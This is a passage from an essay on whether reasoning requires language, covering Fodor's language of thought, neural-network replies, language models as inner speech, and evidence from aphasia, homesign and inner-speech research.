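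One argument for such a code is that people can think an apparently unlimited number of new thoughts, an ability philosophers call *productivity*. A finite brain could do this by combining reusable parts. With 1,000 symbols for people and 100 for relationships between two people, a mind can form 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million simple thoughts from 1,100 symbols. If it also has a symbol for "and", it can keep joining thoughts into longer ones without limit. Critics reply that nobody ever thinks more than a finite number of thoughts, so the unlimited ability this argument tries to explain may not exist.

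The argument from *systematicity*, which Fodor developed with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, avoids this reply because it needs only two thoughts. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. If L stands for loving, the two thoughts are

L(m, j) and L(j, m).

The thought that the bank is behind the station and the thought that the station is behind the bank have the same parts, and the rule that builds one also builds the other. If a mind stored each thought as an unstructured whole, it could easily have one without the other. Similarly, a tourist who has memorized a phrasebook can say "the bank is behind the station" without knowing how to say that the station is behind the bank.

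Fodor's third argument is about learning a first language. He thought that a child learns a word by guessing what it means and testing the guess. To guess that "dog" means dogs, she must already be able to represent dogs, and she can't do that with an English word she hasn't learned. So she needs a medium of thought before she has a language. This seems to start a regress, since she would then need another medium in which to learn that one. Fodor answered that people are born with the medium, much as a computer comes with a machine code it can already run. It follows that people must also be born with whatever concepts they can't build out of simpler ones, and Fodor accepted that there are surprisingly many of these.

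Language models are an awkward case for this argument. Training adjusts their weights to reduce prediction errors, and no programmer supplies an inner code for stating guesses about what words mean. A follower of Fodor could deny that the models have learned what words mean, or say that training has produced an inner code in them. But if training produced the code, it didn't have to exist before the learning started.

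Neural networks also bear on systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either builds its representations from reusable parts, in which case it is only a way of running a language of thought, or it doesn't, and then it can't explain systematicity. Paul Smolensky, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that a network could behave as if it followed symbolic rules without storing separate symbols. In his method, each person gets a list of numbers, **m** for Mary and **j** for John. Each role gets a list too, **a** for the one who loves and **b** for the one who is loved. Leaving out the verb,

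Mary loves John = **m** ⊗ **a** + **j** ⊗ **b**

John loves Mary = **j** ⊗ **a** + **m** ⊗ **b**

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The two results differ, and with suitably chosen lists for the roles, a further multiplication recovers who loves whom. Yet each number in the result can depend on both Mary and John, so no part of the network has to hold a symbol for Mary alone.

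Fodor's side answered that this shows only that a network *can* be systematic. Someone could also build one that isn't, so the method doesn't explain why people always are. Learning could explain this, if a mind encounters so many reversed pairs that reusing the parts is the easiest way to handle them. Smolensky had no network that could test such ideas outside toy problems, but Buckner notes that networks can now produce language at a human level.

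Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended Fodor's view with newer evidence in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They list six features of a language of thought. It has separate parts, which stay the same whatever role they play. It applies predicates to things, as in "the cup is red", and has logical operators such as "not" and "or". Its contents are abstract, and the mind can use them in many kinds of inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these features tend to occur together in human vision and automatic reasoning, and also in infants and animals, who have no natural language. They leave room for thought in other formats, such as images. Their evidence supports structured thought well, but it is weaker support for separate symbols, because a network like Smolensky's could produce much of the same behavior.

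### Structure without English

If the argument from systematicity is sound, any mind with systematic thoughts needs structured representations, and a general intelligence would be hard to imagine without them. Such a mind doesn't need a natural language, though. Roskies makes this point about animals. If they have a language of thought, they can have beliefs without being able to speak or understand speech. The same would be true of a machine.

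In arguments about AI, people often confuse a language of thought with inner speech because they call both "thinking in language". Suppose engineers found that a model represented "Mary loves John" as 0417 2290 1183 and "John loves Mary" as 1183 2290 0417. This would be good evidence of a language of thought, but not of inner speech. The engineers also couldn't read the model's other thoughts until they had worked out what each number stood for, so the discovery wouldn't provide the readable monologue Cannell wanted. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a model without inner speech has no language of thought. Wentworth was sure that a model's values aren't in English, and he may well be right, but they could still have a grammar.

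A chain of thought makes the confusion worse because it is both structured and in English. When it helps a model, the reason could be the structure, the English, or neither. Researchers could test this by training similar models, one to write its steps in English, one in an invented notation with the same structure, and one in symbols with no structure.

### A language model as one part of a mind

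Buckner proposes that researchers use language models as the inner speech of larger systems instead of treating them as candidates for general intelligence. He argues that a model trained only to predict text cannot be an agent because it has absorbed the views of millions of writers and lacks lasting memories, stable goals, a single point of view on the world, and anything like a visual imagination. He has early models such as GPT-3 in mind and allows that the description may not fit later ones, to which developers have added some of the missing features.

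In Buckner's design, other networks would supply these abilities, and the language model would coordinate them. Because it produces one token at a time, it would force the system to handle things one at a time. It would also describe problems in the vocabulary people have developed for causes and goals, and its sentences could combine familiar parts into new plans. The design resembles Dennett's machine running on top of parallel processors, and Buckner draws on Vygotsky and Clark for much of the detail.

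His clearest example is Inner Monologue, a system that Google's robotics researchers described in 2022. In one simulated task, a person asked it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different color. A vision module gave the language model a written description of the scene, and the language model wrote a goal for each block and then an instruction, such as to pick up the yellow block and place it in the blue bowl. Another module carried out the instruction, and a success detector reported in words whether it had worked. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system a hint about why it had failed, the language model proposed looking for a lighter one.

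The words were useful only because separate modules could already recognize a yellow block, grasp it, and detect whether the grasp had succeeded. Buckner also describes Voyager, which used GPT-4 to explore the computer game Minecraft. Voyager received its location and inventory as text and acted by writing code, so it didn't have to see the game or control a body. Even solving a purely verbal puzzle can depend largely on something other than words. In the Game of 24, players must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 alone solved 7.3% of the puzzles. It solved 74% when a program had it propose several possible steps, score them, and drop the hopeless ones.

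The modules must also be able to use what the language model writes. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan doubts that human inner speech can coordinate the mind in this way, because a string of imagined sounds doesn't come with its own interpretation. Buckner thinks this may be less of a problem for neural networks, which are good at translating between text and images, but he leaves open whether the other modules would understand enough. Buckner also denies that all reasoning happens in inner speech, and expects people can do the same task with words, images or other means.

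One of his own examples suggests that a machine's modules don't need words to work together. In Taming Transformers, an image-generating system, one network breaks pictures into reusable visual parts. A transformer learns how these parts fit together across a whole image, and another network turns the arrangement back into a picture. The transformer does for pictures roughly what Carruthers thinks grammar does for human thought.

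## Reasoning in people who have lost or never had language

Cannell predicted that people who lost the brain areas behind their inner monologue could hardly carry out complex plans. Strokes and infections sometimes cause damage that comes close to testing this. People who lose language as adults can show whether reasoning still needs it. To find out whether reasoning needs language to develop, researchers also study the few deaf people who grow up with nobody around them who signs and reach adulthood with hardly any language.

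Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that no kind of thought tested so far requires language. Part of their case is that languages look well designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, for example, and words that belong together tend to stand close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13 in English word order, and to 20 or more in orders that languages rarely use. This is weak evidence against thinking in language, because a language shaped by communication can still be used for thinking. Clark's view is that communication made language good enough to think with. The evidence from the brain is more direct.

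### Finding the language network

The brain's language areas are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They are close to areas with other functions, and their exact position varies from person to person, so averaging many people's scans can make two neighboring areas look like one. Researchers now avoid this by finding the language areas separately in each person.

*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) describes how to locate a person's language network. A volunteer lies in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen, and reads 12-word sentences and strings of 12 invented words, such as "bizby" and "acworrily", one word at a time. Both can be pronounced, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The researchers then look at six large regions where scans of 220 people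 show that language areas usually lie. In each region, they select the tenth of the volume whose response to sentences most exceeds its response to invented words. Together, these patches are that person's *language network*. The researchers can then give the volunteer any other task and measure how strongly the network responds.

The language network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and it is active when people produce sentences as well as when they understand them. It responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to nonsense. If it is inactive during a task, the person probably isn't composing sentences, even silently. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it stays largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, hold things in working memory, read computer code or think about what somebody else believes. Hard puzzles activate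 a different set of areas, the *multiple demand network*, and thinking about other minds activates another set.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logic more thoroughly, with between 17 and 23 healthy adults on each task. In one task, volunteers saw the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7, and the list 6, 8 turn into 8, 6, 8. They had to work out the rule, which could be to copy the last number to the front. The language network responded little or no more when they were looking for a rule than when they were applying one they already knew. It also responded no more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. This second result is less informative because volunteers had to read both kinds of syllogism in English, so the comparison shows only that harder logic doesn't add work for the language network.

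Kean and colleagues conclude that the language of thought is not natural language. Their results are good evidence that logical reasoning isn't done in English. They don't settle whether it uses a sentence-like code of the kind Fodor described, because the strength of a brain response doesn't show what format a thought takes.

At least one finding doesn't fit the general pattern. Ivanova and colleagues showed 21 volunteers drawings of plausible events, such as a cop arresting a criminal, and implausible ones, such as a criminal arresting a cop. Judging whether an event was plausible activated the language network much more than judging which way the drawing was drifting across the screen, though less than judging sentences did. Fedorenko and colleagues nevertheless list judgments about events among the tasks that leave the network largely inactive, which oversimplifies the result. The volunteers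 may have been describing the drawings to themselves. A scan can't show whether they needed to, but testing people whose language network no longer works can.

### Sums without sentences

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their late fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. All three could usually match a word to a picture, but when asked to name 60 pictures aloud, they named only one between them. They also couldn't use grammar to tell who did what to whom. When they had to match a sentence to either a picture of a man killing a lion or one of a lion killing a man, they did no better than chance.

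Varley and colleagues then gave them arithmetic that similarly depends on order and structure. To tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, a person has to track which number has which role, just as with the man and the lion. To solve 36 ÷ (3 × 2), a person has to treat the part in brackets as a unit. The answer is 6, but working from left to right gives 24.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences, who did what to whom (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
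| Addition (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction with the larger number first or second (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division with the larger number first or second (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Only 7 of the men's 52 mistakes on the bracket problems came from working left to right. They also produced numbers between 1 and 2 that kept getting larger without reaching 2, so they could apply a rule over and over.

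The three men probably weren't translating the problems into words. S.A. could match a spoken number between 20 and 100 to its digits less than half the time, and S.O. had trouble with written number words, yet all three understood and wrote small numbers as digits without error. If they had been calculating in number words, their errors with the words should have caused errors in the sums. This counts against Carruthers's idea, based on evidence from bilingual students, that people need words to handle exact numbers. The men could, however, use pencil and paper for intermediate results, much as a language model uses a scratchpad.

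Varley and colleagues overstate the men's performance when they call their basic arithmetic intact. S.O., who had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, got only 11 of 20 divisions right. The study also had no healthy comparison group, and nobody had given the men the same tests before they fell ill. Still, the gap between their arithmetic and their grammar is too large to be explained by the missing baseline.

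Some people have an intellectual disability but close to typical language, such as those with the genetic disorder Williams syndrome. Fedorenko and colleagues cite these people to answer the objection that sentences may be harder than sums, so almost any brain damage would affect them first.

Similar evidence exists for social reasoning. In a false-belief test, a person might see that a candy box contains pencils and then have to predict what a newcomer will expect to find inside. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a patient, PH, whose grammar was severely impaired, including for sentences such as "she thinks that the box is empty". PH was almost perfect on false-belief tests and also passed a nonverbal test about what one person thinks another person believes. Researchers had earlier reported two similar patients.

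S.A. and P.R. later took Ivanova and colleagues' picture test. S.A. judged 91% of the events correctly and P.R. 85%, against an average of 96% for healthy people of their age. When they had to say whether a sentence matched the same pictures, S.A. scored 61% and P.R. 46%, while healthy people scored 98%. So both men could see that a criminal arresting a cop was odd, but S.A. could barely tell which sentence described it, and P.R. couldn't tell at all. Fodor's argument from systematicity relies on this ability, which survived without the grammar that expresses it. P.R.'s picture score was still well below the healthy range, so he may have lost some of this ability.

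S.A. took part again at 78, in Kean and colleagues' study, and solved 25 of 30 puzzles that required finding the missing piece of a pattern of shapes. A second patient, G.S., solved 26. Much of the evidence comes from S.A., whom researchers have tested for about two decades. Relying so heavily on one man would seriously weaken an estimate of how often reasoning survives aphasia, but it matters less for showing that reasoning *can* survive, because one clear case is enough.

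### Larger groups, lower scores

By contrast, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, used much larger samples and found that people with aphasia reasoned less well. They compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had no aphasia after such a stroke. In one test, participants put pictures in order to tell a story, such as people cooking a meal. Those with aphasia earned 35% of the possible points, and those without it earned 61%. On a face-matching test, which requires little reasoning, the groups scored 81% and 84%.

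Baldo and colleagues also gave the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to 81 stroke patients, 46 of whom had aphasia. Participants sort cards by color, shape or number without being told the rule, and the examiner says only whether each choice is correct. Once a participant has found the rule, the round ends and the examiner changes the rule without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 rounds, compared with 4.4 for those without. The seven patients who had the most trouble understanding language did worst. Six of them completed one round and the seventh completed none, so most understood the task but couldn't find a second rule.

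Earlier case studies may have reached a different result because they involved a different kind of patient. Baldo and colleagues point out that people like S.A. have lost grammar but still understand many words and may have some inner speech. They expect such people to reason fairly well, as many of their own patients with poor grammar did. They think patients with Wernicke's aphasia are a better test, because these patients can't produce or understand meaningful language and probably can't talk to themselves meaningfully either. They note that PH, who passed the false-belief tests, did badly at card sorting.

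Many people with aphasia still have some words. In one study, 82% of participants with aphasia said that they could hear the word they wanted in their heads but couldn't say it. *Brain function in language and associated networks* also notes that a stroke rarely removes language entirely. S.A. could be saying single words to himself while he solves a puzzle, but he is unlikely to be reasoning in full sentences, because he can't reliably understand even a short one. His results are therefore good evidence that reasoning doesn't need sentences, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need words.

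The group results also have problems. Strokes can damage tissue outside the language network, and those that cause aphasia tend to be large. In the picture-story study, the damaged area averaged 136 cubic centimeters in patients with aphasia and 32 in the rest. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically, but when groups are so far apart, the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how damage affects scores. It also doesn't correct for the location of the damage. *Non-Verbal Working Memory in Post-Stroke Motor Aphasia* cites a study that found poor nonverbal working memory after left-hemisphere strokes both with and without aphasia, which suggests that some of the deficit comes from damage to something other than language. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that separate networks for language and reasoning might overlap in the damaged tissue.

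The impairments were also not clearly specific to reasoning. Baldo and colleagues also asked participants to point out what was missing from a picture, a test chosen because it needs less reasoning. The gap between the groups was 20 percentage points, compared with 26 for the picture stories, though the smaller gap was no longer statistically significant after the adjustments. By the norms for their age, 5 of the 37 people with aphasia were significantly impaired at arranging the stories and 7 at finding the missing part. Patients' understanding of speech accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their story scores (a correlation of 0.27), compared with about 21% for card sorting.

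One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70% on the picture stories, above the average for stroke patients without aphasia. Baldo and colleagues mention this person in passing while looking for exceptions, and rightly stress that others with the same condition did poorly. The exception counts against the claim that complex reasoning requires language, but it is consistent with their view that language supports such reasoning without being indispensable to it. Fedorenko and colleagues could agree that language isn't indispensable.

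Both sides can also cite Carruthers's example of the room with a blue wall. Baldo and colleagues describe a study in which five people with aphasia had to combine the shape of a space with a landmark, as in that example. The researchers who ran it concluded that language wasn't critical, though it probably helps.

### Growing up without language

These patients all had language as children, so studying them can't show what it did for them then. Most deaf children have hearing parents. If the parents don't sign and the child can't hear speech, the child can go years without encountering a language they can learn. Many such children invent gestures to use at home, which researchers call *homesign*.

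Lupyan and colleagues cite a study in which Dedre Gentner and colleagues tested deaf children in Istanbul who used homesign. The children had to find a card by working out which place in one box matched a place in another, such as the middle shelf. They did worse than hearing children matched to them on a different cognitive task. The deaf children's homesigns also didn't describe where things were in relation to each other, so the children had no ready way to label "the middle one".

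False-belief tests are difficult for people in this position too, even as adults. Lupyan and colleagues cite a study in which deaf adults struggled with the tests despite having watched people deal with one another all their lives. A lack of grammar alone doesn't seem to explain their difficulty. *Mind over grammar* (Siegal, 2001) reviews evidence that deaf children can know grammar and still not reason well about other people's minds. Children may need to hear people talk about what they think, and deaf children in hearing families often miss these conversations.

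The clearest example involves numbers. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who used homesign. Unlike members of remote societies without number words, these adults lived among people who count and use money, so they had good reason to care about exact amounts. They used their fingers to communicate about numbers, but with more than three objects, they often held up the wrong number of fingers. They also couldn't reliably match the number of objects in a set by putting out objects of their own. Their answers were roughly right, so they could estimate quantities above three but not reliably identify the exact number.

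The best-documented case of someone with almost no language is a woman whom Baldo and colleagues call Chelsea. She was born with severe to profound hearing loss, grew up in a rural area, and had no language or formal schooling until she was 32. Her family communicated with her by gesturing and miming. She did household chores and looked after younger siblings. A brain scan was normal. After doctors fitted her with hearing aids, she learned many words but very little grammar, producing sentences such as "The frogs are the boy holding."

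Researchers tested Chelsea several times between ages 32 and 41. She was average or better at finding what was missing from a picture and at copying patterns with blocks, but consistently did badly at arranging pictures into a story. She also took Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, in which a person chooses the piece that completes a pattern. She solved every item that depended only on continuing a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out how the shapes were related. Her parents and two of her sisters scored in the normal range on a harder version of the test.

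Fedorenko and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that people who grow up without language can still learn mathematics, reason about relationships and causes, and learn a great deal about the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Chelsea's case doesn't fit well with their claim about relationships. But others who grew up without language did much better, so her difficulties can't be an inevitable result of it.

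It is also hard to tell what caused her difficulties. Besides lacking language, Chelsea had missed school and most of what other children learn by being told. Baldo and colleagues argue that poor schooling would have lowered all her scores, and that her parents did fine despite leaving school early. This weakens the case for blaming schooling, but her parents still had six and nine years of it. School may also help more with ordering pictures and solving abstract puzzles than with copying blocks.

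### Could language have built what now runs without it?

Lupyan and colleagues accept that language and reasoning use different brain areas, but deny that this makes reasoning independent of language. They suggest that handling sounds and grammar becomes specialized with practice and comes to use its own brain areas, while language may have changed how the rest of the brain categorizes things. For example, people learn new categories more easily when the categories have names, and hearing a word can help them see an object they would otherwise miss. Lupyan and colleagues compare this to a language model that diagnoses patients. The model may use different internal circuits for medicine and for making verbs agree with nouns, but that would not show that it could diagnose patients without having learned from text.

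Adult aphasia can't refute the idea that language helps to build reasoning ability. S.A. fell ill at about 45, and if language helped to build his ability to solve puzzles, it did so long before then. His results can show only that he no longer needs working grammar to solve them.

Fedorenko and colleagues instead argue that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. But the evidence they cite comes from children of about four, who have been learning language for years. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the network changes between six months and three years, because toddlers are hard to scan. Even if the areas were separate from birth, one could still learn from the other.

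People who grew up without language provide a better test, especially when Chelsea is compared with S.A. Both understood many words but had very little grammar, and both took the same colored matrices test. S.A. got all 36 items right, while Chelsea never scored above the 9th percentile. If reasoning depended only on a person's current language ability, they should have done about equally well. The biggest difference between them is that S.A. had a full language for more than four decades, whereas Chelsea went three decades without any. The result is what Lupyan and colleagues would expect. It fits poorly with Baldo and colleagues' view that understanding words sustains adults' reasoning, because Chelsea's scores stayed low even as her vocabulary grew.

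However, this comparison involves only two people, whose lives differed in many other ways. It also can't distinguish between two ways language might have helped S.A. as a child. He might have needed language to think in until he could reason without it. Or language might only have been how he learned most of what he knew, from the names of shapes to the idea that a puzzle has a rule, in which case he needed the information and language was the usual way to get it.

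### Which kinds of necessity survive

S.A. can work out an abstract pattern but can't reliably tell who killed whom in a five-word sentence, so the claim that people must reason in natural-language sentences is false. Cannell's prediction also looks wrong for short problems. These tests are poor evidence about plans that run for months, and a person with severe aphasia might have trouble with such plans simply because nobody can explain things to them.

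Chelsea is more of a problem for Davidson, who thought that a creature without language has no beliefs. Before she was 32 she looked after small children, and it is hard to see how she could have done that without believing that one of them was hungry or about to fall. A follower of Davidson could say that her pointing and miming counted as language, but then something much simpler than English would be enough for belief. Her case doesn't show that a mind without language can be fully general, because she did very badly on some tests.

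It is harder to judge from these studies whether language is necessary in practice. Everything S.A. can do is compatible with Baldo and colleagues' claim that language helps adults reason. To measure how much it helps, researchers would have to remove language without damaging nearby brain tissue, which a stroke doesn't do. Even a precise measurement would apply only to human brains.

The best-supported claim for the necessity of language is that people need it to develop some abilities. The arithmetic of S.A., S.O. and P.R. and the difficulties of the Nicaraguan adults together suggest that people need a learned counting system to acquire exact large numbers, but can go on using those numbers after losing much of their command of number words. The system may not have to be part of a natural language. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that "9" compresses a group of objects as well as "nine"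 does, and a child who learned to count with written digits or a fixed sequence of fingers might do just as well. There is less evidence about understanding false beliefs and solving relational puzzles, and it is less clear whether a learner needs words or just the information that people normally pass on in them.

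## What inner speech does, and how people manage without it

Cannell's fallback argument, that an inner monologue burdens a mind very little, is about healthy minds, not minds damaged by a stroke. In healthy adults, inner speech might help with some tasks, interfere with others or make no difference. Researchers can test this by comparing people who use inner speech often with people who hardly use it, or by blocking a person's inner speech for a few minutes and seeing which tasks they do worse.

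### How often people talk to themselves

Researchers measure inner speech in two main ways, which give very different results. On questionnaires, people rate how often they talk to themselves or how well certain statements describe them. In Hurlburt's Descriptive Experience Sampling, the stricter kind of beeper study, participants make notes after each random beep. Interviewers go through the notes with them within about a day and avoid leading questions, such as whether they were arguing with themselves.

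In beeper studies, people have inner speech at about a quarter of sampled moments on average, which amounts to about four hours of a 16-hour waking day. People who report none may still have some. If someone has inner speech a tenth of the time, 20 random beeps have about a one in eight chance of missing it entirely.

People tend to report much more inner speech on questionnaires than when a beeper prompts them to note what they were just experiencing. In Hurlburt's comparisons, people who rated themselves as heavy inner speakers were hardly more likely than others to report inner speech at the beep. But these comparisons were small. With 12 participants, a sample correlation of zero is compatible with a population correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57, so the two methods could still be moderately related.

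One likely reason for the mismatch is that people describing their lives in general rely on beliefs about themselves, not on memories of particular moments. Fernyhough and Borghi (2023), in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, warn that people's ideas about what kind of mind they have can distort their answers. The methods also measure different things. A man who scolds himself whenever he drops something can truthfully say that he does so "very often" when he drops things, but if he drops something only twice a week, a beeper will almost never sound while he is doing it. The beeper method can also miss inner speech that was happening at the beep, because people have to remember a fleeting moment hours later and think it worth mentioning.

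A quarter is probably the better estimate for an ordinary day, but much of an ordinary day goes to undemanding things like showering and waiting for trains, and Cannell's argument is about demanding work. Fernyhough and Borghi cite a beeper study in which golfers used more inner speech during tournaments than at other times. The average may therefore understate how much people use inner speech when they are trying to do something well.

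### Adults who report little inner speech

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) gave four tasks to adults who had scored low or high on a questionnaire about inner speech. They tested 46 people from the bottom fifth of the 1,037 respondents and 47 from roughly the top three tenths.

In the first task, participants saw five words one at a time and then typed them in order. In some lists the words sounded alike, such as "bought", "taut" and "wart". In the second task, they saw two pictures and decided whether the names of the objects rhymed. *Inner Speech* points out that when rhyme tests use printed words, people can guess from the spelling. Pictures make this harder, and half the rhyming pairs, such as "drawer" and "door", have endings that are spelled differently. In the third task, participants added 3 to one number, subtracted 3 from the next, and kept alternating.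 In one version, nothing on the screen showed whether to add or subtract, so they had to keep track themselves.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar words recalled in the right place (of 5) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right place (of 5) | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, correct | 92% | 84% |
| Rhymes with different spelling, correct | 84% | 78% |
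| Alternating sums without a cue, correct | 95% | 93% |
| Time per sum without a cue | 2.68 seconds | 2.71 seconds |

Nedergaard and Lupyan found that people with less inner speech remembered fewer words and missed more rhymes than people with more inner speech. They found no reliable difference in how quickly the two groups judged rhymes, or in the speed or accuracy of their sums.

In the fourth task, inner speech might have been a disadvantage. Participants had to say whether two animal silhouettes were identical. They took longer to see that two dogs were different (923 milliseconds) than that a dog and a cat were (843 milliseconds), possibly because both dogs bring the same word to mind. If so, people with more inner speech should have had more trouble with the two dogs, but the groups did equally well. This supports Cannell, though inner speech may have little time to interfere in a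 task that takes less than a second.

Judging by the memory scores, the groups may not have been so different. People with more inner speech recalled 0.76 fewer words when the words on a list sounded alike than when they didn't, and people with less recalled 0.67 fewer. Nedergaard and Lupyan had thought the drop might be smaller in the second group, because someone who doesn't say the words silently has less reason to mix up ones that sound alike. Many people with less inner speech were probably still using the sounds of the words in some form.

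Nedergaard and Lupyan found that the 13 people with less inner speech who said the words aloud in the memory task remembered about as many as the group with more inner speech. The results for rhymes were similar. Speech seems to help with these tasks whether it is silent or aloud. But participants chose whether to talk aloud, and those who did may have been trying harder.

People may have found substitutes for words when doing the sums. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), where Nedergaard works, some said they tapped their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for the other.

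People with less inner speech may just have been less careful. They didn't do worse at the sums, which is some evidence against this, but both groups got at least 93% of the sums right, so there was little room for a difference. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium to large effects. Nedergaard and Lupyan also didn't register their predictions in advance, so it is less clear which results they expected.

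They proposed the name *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) considers their results an original contribution but argues that they are not compelling evidence that anyone completely lacks inner speech. This is a fair criticism, since many people in their low group reported having some. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt treats anendophasia as an experience rather than a theoretical construct. If he is right, careful descriptions of what a person experiences at particular moments are better evidence of anendophasia than any memory test. Cannell's argument depends less on whether anyone has no inner speech than on how well people do with very little.

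### Blocking the words

People who have lived with little inner speech for years have had time to find other methods. To see what happens when people suddenly can't use it, researchers use *verbal interference*, as Spelke did in the room with the blue wall. Participants often repeat a word or syllable aloud while doing another task, since it is hard to say "the, the, the" aloud while saying something different silently. If they get worse at the other task, they may have been using words for it. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also use verbal interference in studies of visual memory, to stop people from remembering a description instead of a picture.

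People may also do worse while repeating a word because they are doing two things at once. Suppose someone can solve 20 puzzles in silence but only 14 while repeating "the". If they solve 15 while tapping a foot, then having a second task probably accounts for five of the six lost puzzles, and losing inner speech for only one. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* compares this to talking on the phone while driving, which can impair people as badly as being drunk. That impairment isn't evidence that driving depends on inner speech.

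The tapping task also has to be as demanding as the talking task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes an experiment in which people did worse on a false-belief task during verbal interference but not during a nonverbal second task, which suggested that they needed words to think about other minds. When other researchers matched the verbal and nonverbal tasks more closely for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive. The later result fits better with the patients who passed false-belief tests despite severe aphasia.

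Some effects of verbal interference seem to come from losing inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan describe earlier experiments in which people switched between adding and subtracting. Verbal interference made them perform worse when they had to remember which came next, but not when a color or symbol showed them. They had a second task in both cases, so the extra effort can't easily explain the difference. Apparently they had been using inner speech to remind themselves what to do. Fernyhough and Borghi also report that verbal interference affects cycling more than visual or spatial interference does, which suggests that people use inner speech to keep themselves going.

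Words can affect perception in a similar way. According to *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (2026), speakers of different languages sometimes perform differently on tasks involving color or motion, but the difference often disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time. For example, someone whose language has separate words for light and dark blue might tell the two apart more easily only because the words come to mind during the task.

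The experiments on switching can be reconciled with Nedergaard and Lupyan's finding that people with less inner speech were no worse at alternating sums. Verbal interference takes away a method that people use out of habit and gives them no time to learn another. Similarly, a driver who always follows a navigation app may get lost if it fails, even though people who have never owned one still get home. Interference can therefore make inner speech look more necessary than it is.

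Verbal interference can also leave some uses of language undisturbed. Repeating a syllable occupies the mouth and the sounds of speech, but Carruthers thinks people can build sentences without sound, and they might still be able to do that while repeating the syllable.

### Shorthand, pictures and signs

Inner speech can be as full as ordinary speech, with a tone and an accent, or it can have hardly any sound. Vygotsky expected it to become shorter as children learned to talk silently. A cook who thinks "lid" may mean that the rice is about to boil over, so she should take the lid off and turn down the heat. One word is enough to prompt her because she already knows the rest. Fernyhough and Borghi ask a related question, how people can tell themselves anything new, and answer that inner speech can also direct a person's actions, much as speech directs other people's.

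It is uncertain how common this *condensed* inner speech is. People report it on questionnaires, but beeper studies haven't always strongly supported it. There is some indirect evidence from reading. Fernyhough and Borghi describe a study in which people who could pronounce words faster also read aloud faster, while silent reading speed was more closely related to vocabulary and knowledge of concepts. Readers therefore probably don't pronounce every word in full in their heads. But electrodes can detect speech-muscle activity during inner speech, so at least some inner speech is close to talking.

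Some thoughts seem to have no words or pictures. Nedergaard and Lupyan say people report such thoughts at about 22% of beeps. One participant was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, without experiencing any words or picturing either vehicle. She may have been forming a sentence without noticing it, in which case a device that could read her brain's language system might find words she couldn't report. Or she may have been thinking in some other format, in which case the device would find no words.

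Cannell suggested that deaf people's inner monologue probably develops visually. That reasonably describes someone who signs silently to herself, but her signs still have a vocabulary and a grammar, and an interpreter could translate them. A mental picture of a truck has no vocabulary or grammar, so it could only be described. Some people also see words in their heads instead of hearing them. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a man who sometimes saw them as if on a teleprompter.

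A perfect transcript of an average person's inner speech would be blank for about three quarters of the day, and some of the rest might be single words like "lid". It could still help someone check for bad intentions, although a blank transcript wouldn't show that the person had no plans. The questions that most clearly separated Nedergaard and Lupyan's two groups were about rehearsing future conversations and revising past ones, so a transcript might well reveal a lie that somebody was preparing to tell.

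### Switching it off

Wentworth said that people can simply turn off their inner monologue. This seems easier for some people than for others. Nedergaard and Lupyan mention ongoing work in which people with more inner speech report more trouble shutting it off. Wentworth and the commenter who agreed with him may have found it easy because they had less inner speech to stop.

Wentworth's claim that thoughts run faster without words has less support. In the alternating sums, people with less inner speech were no quicker than the others. This tests the claim only indirectly, because people with a lot of inner speech may not use it for every sum. Words would also be more likely to slow a longer piece of reasoning, though condensed inner speech might cause little delay even then. Wentworth's impression of speed could also be misleading, because a thought can feel finished until someone tries to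 put it into words and finds a gap.

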